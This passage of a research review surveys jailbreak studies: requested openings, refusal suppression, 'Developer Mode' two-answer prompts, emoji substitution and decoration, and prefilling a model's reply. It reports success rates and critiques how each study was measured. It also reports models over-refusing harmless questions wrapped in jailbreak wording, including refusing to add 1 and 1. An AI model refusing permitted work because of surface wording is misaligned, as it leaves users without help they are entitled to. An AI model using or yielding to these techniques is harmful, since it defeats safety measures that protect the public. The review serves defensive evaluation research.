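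Wei and colleagues argued from these results that larger models alone would not solve the problem. This kind of safety training penalises a model for moving too far from its original predictions, so some conflict between safety and prediction is part of the method. They also doubted that developers could fix the problem by training against known jailbreaks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt they tried, and even refused a harmless question inside one, but at least one other prompt worked for each of the 32 requests, partly because they made 28 attempts at each.

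### Whether the answers were useful

In this study an answer counted as harmful if it was on topic and contained harmful content. Wei and colleagues did not score its quality or accuracy, though they remark that the answers often seemed informative. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that this is a serious gap in much of the research on jailbreaks, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless. Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether the reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. It then converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and computes

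score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the request were for a bread recipe. A reply that names the ingredients but gives no quantities might get 2 out of 5 for being specific and 4 out of 5 for being convincing, which become 0.25 and 0.75 and give a score of 0.5. A cheerful promise to help with bread, followed by nothing, would get the lowest rating on both and a score of 0. A judge that only looks for refusals would count both replies as complete successes.

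This matters particularly for requested openings, because they make a reply start agreeably whatever follows. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a cheerful opening and then only repeated the user's question, cut into short pieces in a list. Two existing automatic judges rated this a complete jailbreak, while StrongREJECT gave it 0. Refusal suppression causes a related problem for judges that search for stock refusal phrases, since it discourages the model from using those phrases even when it refuses.

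To check their method, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks, several of them from *Jailbroken*. This gave 1,361 answers, each with a median human rating between 0 and 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the ratings by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated them by 0.01. HarmBench, a classifier trained by other researchers to recognise harmful answers, did nearly as well. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

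Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap in their 2026 comparison of judges. When requests were translated into languages with little training data, a keyword search rated 96.0% of the attempts as successful, while a model following StrongREJECT's instructions rated 2.7% as successful. Translation is a different technique from setting the first words, and the gap may be smaller for prompts in plain English. Still, a high success rate from a keyword search is almost no evidence that a jailbreak produced anything harmful.

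Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 harmful requests. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective methods had another language model rewrite the request, either by trial and error or as an attempt at persuasion. Most scores were well below those in the papers that introduced the methods. Stricter scoring is one reason, and better safety tuning could be another, since some of the models were newer.

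### What the wording costs in accuracy

A jailbreak may also make the model worse at the task. To test this separately from refusal, Souly and colleagues gave the same 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety tuning. Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, so differences in score had to come from the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions wrapped in the jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in safety-tuned models tended to produce worse answers.

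The loss seemed largest for jailbreaks that encode the request. A requested opening leaves the question readable, so one would expect a smaller loss, but the instructions around the question can also cause one. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, measured this on 11 ordinary tasks, such as judging grammar, recognising sarcasm and solving school maths problems. They asked 11,000 questions in each of 24 versions, including one with refusal suppression, and compared the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2.

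Refusal suppression lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 78.6% to 67.1%, and Llama 2 70B's from 65.0% to 56.5%. Llama 2 13B lost less than 3 points, and the 7B model gained slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave few invalid answers, so most of its loss came from wrong ones. The rule against negative statements about the subject may be a cause, because the right answer in several tasks can be negative, such as "not funny" or "unacceptable". Salinas and Morstatter did not test the rules one at a time, so this is a guess.

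Ordinary format requests can lower accuracy just as much. When the researchers asked Llama 2 70B to answer in XML, a data format, its accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as with refusal suppression. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.4% with XML, 78.5% with JSON and 79.6% with no set format. Smaller changes had much less effect on accuracy. A single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 11,000 answers, but about as many became right as became wrong, so accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original.

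Two popular role-play jailbreaks reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy to 6.3% and 4.1%, mainly because it refused to answer. The questions were harmless, so the model was probably reacting to the wording of the jailbreaks. This over-refusal looks like the result of training against known jailbreak prompts.

Jailbreaks have since come to reduce accuracy much less, at least for the best models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. These are averages over many kinds of jailbreak, so a requested opening could reduce performance by more or less. But developers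 can no longer count on a jailbreak making a model much less capable, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this in arguments that a model is safe.

### Newer models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides the most useful recent test of a requested opening. Luo and Han ran the prefix injection and refusal suppression prompts from *Jailbroken* separately, alongside the plain requests. Each of six models answered 100 harmful requests five times per prompt at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off, and the HarmBench classifier judged the answers. The table gives the average success rate per attempt.

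| Model | Plain request | Requested opening | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 30.2% | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.2% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 4.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 5.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 3.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The requested opening more than doubled the success rate on Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It made almost no difference on the other four models, and did slightly worse than the plain request on three of them. Those differences mean little because they are small and the judge makes mistakes. On GPT-4o, for example, the difference was about seven answers out of 500. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 82% of a sample of answers from models without defences, though the researchers had deliberately included tests whose automatic labels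 looked doubtful. Some of the successes with plain requests may also be answers that current safety policies allow.

Refusal suppression stayed effective for longer, raising GPT-4o's rate from 4.6% to 28.0%. With five tries, it succeeded on 38% of the requests, against 7% for plain ones. It had little or no effect on Claude Sonnet 4. It seems more likely that GPT-4o had learned to resist only one of the two devices than that developers had removed the conflict between following instructions and refusing, which should have stopped both from working. This partly supports Wei and colleagues' doubts about training against known jailbreaks. The prompts had also been public since 2023, so the results may show resistance to familiar wording more than to requested openings in general.

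The 4.4% for Llama 2 7B is far below the 42.1% that Qi and colleagues measured on the same model with a five-token prefill, though the comparison is rough because the requests, judges and openings were different. With c = 42.1% and d = 3.2%, the formula above would imply that the model wrote the requested opening in only about 3% of its replies. The model may instead have written the opening more often and then refused, since the instruction was still in the prompt and could have made the request look suspicious. Luo and Han's success rates don't show which of these happened.

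Luo and Han also tested refusal suppression, without the requested opening, on two smaller models from 2026, using 200 harmful requests. It succeeded on 5.0% of the requests with GPT-5.4-mini and 66.5% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They did not test plain requests for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 66.5% was due to refusal suppression, but a model that gives harmful answers to two thirds of such requests is poorly protected either way. They left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the success rates of jailbreaks in trial runs were close to zero.

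Requesting a set opening had little effect on stronger models in a harmless setting much like the maths tutor above. In Zhao, Yu and colleagues' *SHAPE* (2026), a system message told models to guide students through linear algebra problems and to give a direct answer only if the student already knew the concepts. An instruction to begin with words that promise a direct answer lowered how often Claude Opus 4.5 held back the answer when it should from 94% to 90%, and lowered the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99% to 97%. GPT-5 held back 90% of the time with the requested opening. The paper gives its normal rate as 91% in one part and 100% in another, so the drop could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

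Other instructions worked far better on some of the same models. With a role-play prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 held back only 24% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 4%. Constraints such as a ban on clarifying questions or a limit on length lowered the rate to 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 but left it at 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt that banned refusal phrases, which Zhao and colleagues call refusal suppression, lowered the rates to 32% and 17%, respectively. But the prompt also included commands to ignore all earlier instructions and give the final answer, so the ban may have contributed little.

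The tutoring results are weak evidence about harmful requests. The tutoring rule came from a system message, and a model that drops it to follow a student's instruction may still refuse to help with a crime, because safety tuning has trained that refusal much more heavily. No independent test seems to have measured the effect of a requested opening alone on harmful requests to the strongest models of late 2026. Such a test would need new openings as well as the published ones, and should record both how often the model writes the requested words and how often it gives a harmful answer.

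## Emoji as answer labels, decoration and substitutes for words

An emoji can play three roles in a jailbreak, and results for one role are little evidence about the others. As a label, it marks the answer, as when a user asks the model to put a ☀️ in front of it. As decoration, it changes the prompt's tone but not its content, as in "🎉 How do I bake bread?" As a substitute, it replaces a word, as in "How do I bake 🍞?" Labels are closely related to requested openings, while substitution is closer to a cipher. There is fairly good evidence that substitution weakens refusals in some models, weaker evidence that decoration does, and almost none for labels.

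### Labels on two answers

The best-known emoji labels come from the "Developer Mode" prompts of 2023. These told ChatGPT to pretend it had a special testing mode and to answer every question twice, once normally and once as if that mode were on. Each answer had to begin with a tag containing a padlock emoji.

Suppose the student using the maths tutor from the previous section asks for a 🌙 answer from the usual tutor and a ☀️ answer from a cheerful tutor who always gives results. The model could write "🌙 Try splitting 24 into 20 and 4. ☀️ 408." Only the first answer follows the school's rule. The sun emoji acts as a requested opening in the middle of the reply, after the model has already held back once. If safety tuning acts mainly on the opening tokens, a second answer further down might have less protection. But text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so the first answer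 could also make the second one safer.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

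Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each pair of prompts and grouped similar prompts together. This produced 131 groups, 11 of which had at least nine prompts. They call the Developer Mode group "Advanced". Forty user accounts shared prompts from this group over 280 days. The prompts averaged 934 tokens, more than twice the average for the group based on the original "Do Anything Now" persona. According to Salinas and Morstatter, one Developer Mode prompt was the second most upvoted prompt on the website JailbreakChat in late November 2023.

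Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They tried each prompt five times on each question, for a total of 107,250 responses per model. The most effective Developer Mode prompt got an answer in 99.4% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 98.9% on GPT-4. On the other four models, the best prompt in the group got an answer in between 86% and 91% of attempts.

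These figures overstate the prompts' effect. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, and GPT-4 answered 44.2%, because the list included requests for legal advice, financial advice and political campaign material. The questions about illegal activity are more informative. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of them without a jailbreak and an average of 51.7% with one of the 55 jailbreaks. Another language model judged whether each reply answered the question, and its judgments matched human labels in about 90% of a sample. It did not check whether the answers were true, and the Developer Mode prompt told the model being tested to make up anything it didn't know.

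None of this shows that the padlock emoji had any effect. The typical Developer Mode prompt also contained a false history of the mode, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a rule against refusing and a threat. Shen and colleagues tested each prompt as a whole and never tried the persona without the tag. Their collection also includes a group called "Opposite", whose prompts ask for two answers but label them with words, so the two-answer format doesn't need emoji.

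Other researchers have mostly attributed the effect of such prompts to different components. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) classes Developer Mode as "privilege escalation", meaning that the prompt claims a higher level of access, and notes that people often combine this with pretending. *JailbreakLens* (2024) distinguishes between sentences that describe a persona, sentences that constrain the output and sentences that only specify a format. An answer label on its own would count as a format instruction, which that taxonomy does not treat as an attempt to get past a model's defences.

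*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) supports this view indirectly. It altered a different persona prompt by changing the characters' names, mentioning the persona less often, and shortening or deleting the rules about never refusing and always giving detail. The altered prompts worked less well than the original. Developer Mode also had a persona and a rule against refusing, so these are the more likely causes of its success.

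A researcher could easily test the label's effect by keeping the persona and varying only the label, using an emoji, a word, a plain number or nothing, and then repeating the test without the persona. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%, the test would need nearly 400 requests for each version. The judge would also have to score the two answers separately, since a reply that contains both a refusal and a harmful answer is easy to misclassify.

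The average success rate of the 55 original jailbreaks fell from 67.1% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% on the November version, while the rate for plain questions stayed at about 41%. Adding one of these jailbreaks therefore now lowered the chance of success on average. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working. This suggests that OpenAI had added something that recognised the wording of known jailbreaks, whatever the question. Rewording the prompts restored part of their effect.

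### Substitution and decoration in the largest experiment

The main evidence on the other two roles comes from *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, by Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025). They had a language model use emoji to rewrite each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. Some emoji replaced sensitive words, while others at the front made the request look like a game, a riddle or fiction. People then checked the rewrites and corrected any that had changed the meaning.

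For example, the harmless request "Write a step-by-step guide to baking bread" might be rewritten as "🎉 Explain how a 👩‍🍳 turns 🌾 into 🍞". The researchers compared the emoji prompts with two controls. In one, they turned the emoji back into words, which here would give "Party: explain how a baker turns wheat into bread". In the other, they deleted the emoji and left the gaps, as in "Explain how a turns into".

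They ran each experiment three times on seven models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table shows the percentage of replies rated 5.

| Model | Original request | Emoji version | Emoji turned into words | Emoji deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 65.8% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 47.5% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 65.2% | 55.2% | 21.9% |
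| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 64.0% | 42.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 28.5% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 40.2% | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 32.5% |

The increase from 0% to 65.8% on GPT-4o overstates the effect of the emoji, because the rewriting also changed the sentence around them, sometimes replacing a blunt request with a vaguer one. The version with words keeps most of the new sentence, so its 14.0% is a fairer baseline. The difference from that baseline is still about 52 percentage points.

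Emoji had a much smaller effect on the other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the most harmful kind of reply to 55.2% of the rewritten requests without emoji, and adding emoji raised this by 10 percentage points. The increase was about 10 points on Qwen2.5 72B and between 21 and 31 points on the remaining four models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B, most of the rise over the original requests came from the rewording. Comparing only the original and emoji columns would make emoji look like the main problem for all seven models.

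The column for deleted emoji is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 72B still got the highest rating, a 5, for 32.5% of its replies, even though a request without its key words should be nearly useless. Perhaps the remaining words were enough to guess the meaning, or the judge gave that rating too easily. On Llama 3 8B, the incomplete sentences did slightly better than the complete ones (7.1% against 2.3%), which would make sense if the sensitive words help trigger its refusals.

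The models tended to respond with long explanations of the emoji, so the researchers added an instruction to answer directly and briefly. This instruction resembles refusal suppression because it discourages apologies and explanations. If the original requests didn't include it, the instruction accounts for some of the gap between the original requests and the emoji versions. Brief answers also have less room for detail, so some of the replies rated 5 may have been of little practical use.

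Cui and colleagues separated substitution from decoration by removing one kind of emoji at a time from 50 of the requests. The "decoration only" version kept the emoji at the front but put the sensitive words back in plain text. The "substitution only" version had no emoji at the front.

| Model | Both | Decoration only | Substitution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 40% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 36% | 42% |
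| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44% | 10% | 44% |

Removing the substitutions lowered the rate by 18 points on average (range 8 to 34). Removing the decoration lowered it by about 4 points on average and made no difference on two models. Substitution therefore seems to matter more, though the two mattered equally on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

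With 50 requests, GPT-4o's fall from 64% to 58% without decoration is a difference of only three requests. If decoration had no effect and three requests changed outcome by chance, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The fall to 40% without substitution is a difference of 12 requests, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Decoration may have more effect when the sensitive words are in plain text. GPT-4o's rate was 40% with decoration and plain words, against 14.0% in the earlier test, where the researchers had turned all the emoji into words. Cui and colleagues take this kind of comparison as evidence that decoration has an effect. But the 40% comes from 50 requests and the 14.0% from all 520, and other models gave different results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was almost the same in both tests, and Qwen2.5 72B's was lower with decoration (10%) than without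 it (30.3%). A playful tone probably weakens refusals in some models, but these numbers are too noisy to show which.

The researchers also added emoji to prompts from three existing jailbreak methods. Two of these use a language model to rewrite a request by trial and error, and the third sets the request inside layers of fiction. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of method and model, by 2 to 30 percentage points and about 14 on average. Many of the increases are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 21. The test combined substitution and decoration, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

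When the researchers translated the words around the emoji into Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian but kept the emoji the same, every model still produced some replies with the highest rating. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 36% in Russian to 76% in French. These results again come from 50 requests, so the order of the languages is uncertain.

### Why a substitute might weaken a refusal

A model could hardly give a harmful answer without understanding the request, so emoji substitution probably doesn't work only by hiding the meaning. Cui and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, replaced only the sensitive words with emoji, and asked four models whether the emoji conveyed something harmful. GPT-4o said yes for 87%, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 81%, Qwen2.5 7B for 65% and Llama 3 8B for 41%. All the requests were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly label harmless requests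 as harmful. The models may also recognise harm more readily when asked to look for it.

The same kind of replacement gave the researchers a cleaner test of refusal, because the rest of the sentence didn't change. For each pair of requests, they took the first token of the model's refusal and computed

change = log P(token | emoji version) − log P(token | original)

A negative value means the emoji made the model less likely to start a refusal. If the probability fell from 95% to 60%, for example, the change would be about −0.46 (with natural logarithms). The values were consistently negative for the three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B), which refused every original request but not every emoji version.

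This fits the shallow-alignment account. However, the test only looked for refusal phrases, and in one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B began agreeably but gave no detailed content. The experiment therefore shows that substitution weakens refusals even without rewording, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives a useful harmful answer.

Cui and colleagues trace the effect to how models process emoji. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words but usually breaks an emoji into fragments. In GPT-4o's tokeniser, the word "scroll" is one token, while the scroll emoji is two, neither of them related to the word. Of the 1,393 emoji the researchers checked, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B split more than 97% into several tokens. A model can learn what these fragments mean from its initial training, but its safety tuning may contain few harmful requests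 written with them.

This plausible explanation is a version of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed for Base64, but the tokeniser result alone doesn't establish it. Rare words and names also break into fragments, and a model can still refuse requests that contain them. A better test would compare emoji that have their own token with similar ones that don't. If the fragments are the cause, emoji with their own token should weaken refusals less. If the cause is that safety tuning rarely includes emoji in harmful requests, the number of tokens should make little difference.

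The researchers also plotted the models' internal states at the last token of each prompt, and the emoji versions clustered separately from the originals. They suggest that the emoji moved the requests outside the region where the models had learned to refuse. This is possible, but almost any unusual format would probably produce separate clusters. Stronger support would be evidence that the distance between a request's original and emoji versions predicts whether the model answers it.

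Finally, they propose that models have learned bad associations from emoji on the web. They searched about 100,000 documents from C4, a public collection of web text, for the 61 emoji that appeared most often in their rewritten prompts. Roughly a third of these emoji turned up in contexts such as gambling, fraud and illegal downloads. This seems to be the weakest of their explanations. Only 398 documents contained any of the 61 emoji, and the researchers did not compare them with other emoji. They had also chosen emoji that suit harmful requests, so some overlap with harmful web pages is unsurprising.

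Emoji can also reach a model as pictures. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *ECHA* that chains of emoji, shown as images to seven models that accept them, succeeded in over 81% of single attempts. A model doesn't process pictures with its text tokeniser, so split tokens can't fully explain every emoji jailbreak. Emoji can also appear inside a prefill or affect a guard model's decision about a text, but these mechanisms differ from replacing words in the user's request with emoji.

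### Training on words can carry over to emoji

A small test in *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety training in words carries over to emoji, at least for simple substitutions, so developers may not need to train models on emoji separately. The researchers gave models extra safety training in English, Chinese and Korean, and measured how often emoji prompts modelled on those of Cui and colleagues succeeded before and after. Before the training, the prompts succeeded 29% of the time when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced and 33% of the time when the emoji only hinted at the meaning.

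After training with one of four standard methods, the rates fell to 3–10% for close matches and 4–21% for hints. The researchers' own method adds a small classifier that estimates harm from the model's state at a middle layer, where requests with the same meaning cluster together whatever their language. The model then learns to use that estimate when it replies. On emoji, this method brought the rates to 3% and 11%, no better than the best standard method, which reached 3% and 4%.

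This is good evidence against the strongest form of the tokeniser account, in which the model processes requests written in emoji so differently that training on words can't affect how it handles them. Prompts that only hint at their meaning remained harder to refuse under every method, probably because the model has to work out what the user wants before it can recognise the harm. The emoji test measured only success on harmful prompts, so a model that had learned to refuse anything strange would get the same score. Developers should also check that the model still answers harmless questions containing emoji.

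### What 50 prompts can show

Small tests of emoji prompts can easily make models look different when they aren't. In *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (January 2026), Gopinadh and Hussain tried 50 prompts on four small open-weight models. Some prompts had emoji between the words, and others used a sequence of emoji in place of an instruction. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each gave restricted content in reply to five prompts (10%), Llama 3 8B to three (6%) and Qwen 2 7B to none. Gopinadh and Hussain describe Qwen 2 7B as completely resistant.

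A success rate from 50 prompts is an estimate of the rate one would find with many more prompts of the same kind, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it could reasonably be. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 5 successes in 50, p is 0.10 and the interval runs from about 4% to 21%. With 3 in 50, it runs from 2% to 16%. With none in 50, it runs from 0% to 7%.

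These intervals overlap, so the ranking is weak. If Qwen 2 7B's true failure rate were 5%, it would have about an 8% chance of showing no failures in 50 prompts (0.95^50). Even the largest gap, between five successes and none, could be luck. If two models were equally vulnerable and five prompts each worked on only one of them, all five would work on the same model one time in 16. With four models, a gap like this between some pair is even more likely.

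Gopinadh and Hussain nevertheless report a highly significant difference between the models, with a chi-square statistic of 32.94 and p below 0.001. This test compares the observed numbers of outcomes with those expected if all the models behaved alike. Calculating the statistic from the paper's counts of successful, partly successful and failed attempts for each model gives only about 9.4, with p around 0.15, which is not significant at the paper's threshold of 0.05.

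The paper's compliance measure is also inconsistent. It counts every reply as "compliant" with ethical guidelines unless the attack succeeded, so Gemma 2 9B's five successes should give 90% compliance. The paper reports 66% and treats this low figure as a sign that the model is especially vulnerable.

More basically, the study did not test the same requests in plain words. The 10% could therefore be no higher than the rate for plain requests, or even lower if the emoji made some requests too obscure to answer. The scoring is also uncertain because it began with a keyword search that treated words including "harm" and "attack" as signs of success, though a refusal can easily contain either. The researchers checked the labels by hand, which should have caught many such errors, but they acknowledge that ambiguous replies were difficult to classify.

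*Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026), a second paper that appeared in August, argues that safety tests rely too heavily on ordinary text. It describes testing 50 prompts on the same four models and reports the same success rates, including 66% compliance for Gemma 2 9B, and the same chi-square statistic of 32.94. A new run would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers, so the paper appears to reuse the January data, and the two papers should count as one experiment.

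## Writing the start of the model's reply for it

A user who asks for a set opening, or for an emoji in front of the answer, depends on the model to write it. A prefill doesn't have this weakness, because the caller writes the first k tokens of the reply. If ŷ_1 to ŷ_k are those fixed tokens and x is the request, the model starts generating at token k+1, with probabilities

P(y_(k+1) | x, ŷ_1 ... ŷ_k)

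Developers have mostly used prefills to control format. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt describes a smart-home device and the developer starts the reply with "{", the character that opens a JSON object. The model continues with the device's name, size, price and colours. Without the brace, the model might have begun with a polite sentence, which would cause an error in a program that can read only JSON.

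A prefill can also determine the content of an answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and the prefill ends with "it would be green because". The model can give any reason, but it can't pick a different colour without contradicting the prefill.

In the invented maths tutor example, writing "The answer is" at the start of the tutor's reply, instead of asking the tutor to begin with those words, raised the student's chance of getting the answer from about 28% to 90%, because the tutor could no longer leave them out. Training a model to ignore instructions about its first words therefore doesn't protect it from prefills.

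### A test of 50 open-weight models

Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. According to Struppek and colleagues, most later studies tried only a few models and a few kinds of opening. Their own test in February 2026 covered 50 open-weight models from six providers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

The researchers mainly used ClearHarm, a set of 179 requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These requests are unambiguously harmful, unlike many in older test sets. For 20 of the 23 kinds of prefill, a version of Gemma 3 27B without its safety tuning wrote five openings for each request. A program produced the other three kinds by altering the text of existing openings.

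Two guard models judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated its help towards the harmful goal at 4 or more out of 5 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful. Neither model was given the prefill, so an agreeable opening could not raise the score by itself. This makes the figures more trustworthy than those from a search for refusal phrases.

The paper gives the most detail on six large models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Next. With the most effective kind of prefill for each model, four of them gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests, GLM-4.7 to 74% and Qwen3-Next Thinking to about 32%. When a request counted as a success if any of the 23 kinds of prefill worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

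How much of this is due to the prefill depends on the model. Given the same number of tries without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 and most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models still gave at least one harmful answer to a large share of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking had one of the highest refusal rates without a prefill, so the prefill probably accounts for most of the success rate of over 90% against it.

Larger models were not safer. In the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, models of different sizes were about equally vulnerable, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family larger ones were more vulnerable. However, this comparison used the success rate over all 115 tries, which was close to 100% for most models. Two models could both score 98% and still differ considerably in how often a single try succeeds. The results make a large benefit of size unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate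 one.

### Which openings worked

An opening with just "sure" and an offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of the requests, averaged over the six models. One that also named the request succeeded on 47.1%, and more elaborate openings succeeded more often than either.

A likely reason is that a general offer of help leaves the model more ways to continue. If the maths tutor's reply starts with "Sure, I can help with that", it can go on with "What have you tried so far?" and follow the school's rule without contradicting itself. If the reply starts with "Sure, 17 × 24 is", the tutor has to break off mid-sentence to follow the rule. A model can likewise follow a vague "sure" with safety advice or a harmless alternative.

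Openings with scrambled text did poorly. The researchers tried reversing the text, breaking up sentences with punctuation and inserting distractors such as emoji. A plausible reason for the low scores is that a prefill works by resembling the start of a normal answer, and stray symbols reduce the resemblance. Unreadable output is unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers cleaned up such answers automatically before the judges saw them.

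In experiments by Cui and colleagues, emoji weakened refusals mainly by replacing sensitive words in the request. In a prefill, emoji only interrupt text that the model would otherwise probably continue.

The averages also don't show that some kinds of prefill worked well on one or two models and badly on the rest. A developer who tests a single opening could therefore easily conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

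### Mixed results for reasoning models

Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning for most models that reason before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning usually contained well-organised instructions or computer code.

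That makes sense for a downloaded model, because its user can read the reasoning as easily as the answer. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal. The success rates for these models are therefore higher than a prefill could achieve on such a service, and are not directly comparable with rates from studies that judge only the final answer.

When the prefill was in its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to only 25% of the requests over all the tries. This fits what Yamaguchi and colleagues found in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome, refusal or compliance, is determined gradually during reasoning. A few fixed words at the start should then matter less than in a model whose first sentence often determines the outcome. But applying the prefills differently raised the rate to at least 99% for both GPT-OSS models.

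Qwen3-Next Thinking also looked safer against general prefills than against prefills tailored to it. The best general kind succeeded on about 32% of requests, a tailored one on 54.8%, and a further variation on 83.8%. The researchers still see these two families as an improvement on earlier models. But a low success rate in a standard test is weak evidence of safety, because they found the tailored prefills without much effort.

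### How useful the answers were

The prefills that worked on GPT-OSS-120B often made it much less accurate. It normally scored 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, but almost every kind of prefill lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell by an average of 14.8 points. An attacker can avoid a large drop by using a tailored prefill, which reduced the losses to 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

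The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on the maths problems with most prefills. The main exceptions were prefills that disrupted the text, and these also tended to fail as jailbreaks.

Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts rather than reasoning, so an answer could be dangerous even if the model has become worse at maths. But their study tested mostly general questions and no specialised technical problems, where lost accuracy would matter more.

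They also relied entirely on automated judges to score the answers. When they read some of the answers, they found that the judges had made a few mistakes in both directions. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, but expect that most were, because the models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That reasoning is less convincing for GPT-OSS-120B, because its accuracy fell sharply under most of the prefills.

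Someone who can prefill an open-weight model can also edit the model to remove its refusals. The usual method, called abliteration, deletes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Struppek and colleagues sent the 179 requests to edited versions of three models, five times each and with no prefill. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of the requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and GPT-OSS-120B to 98.3%. The unedited models reached roughly the same rates with all the prefills combined.

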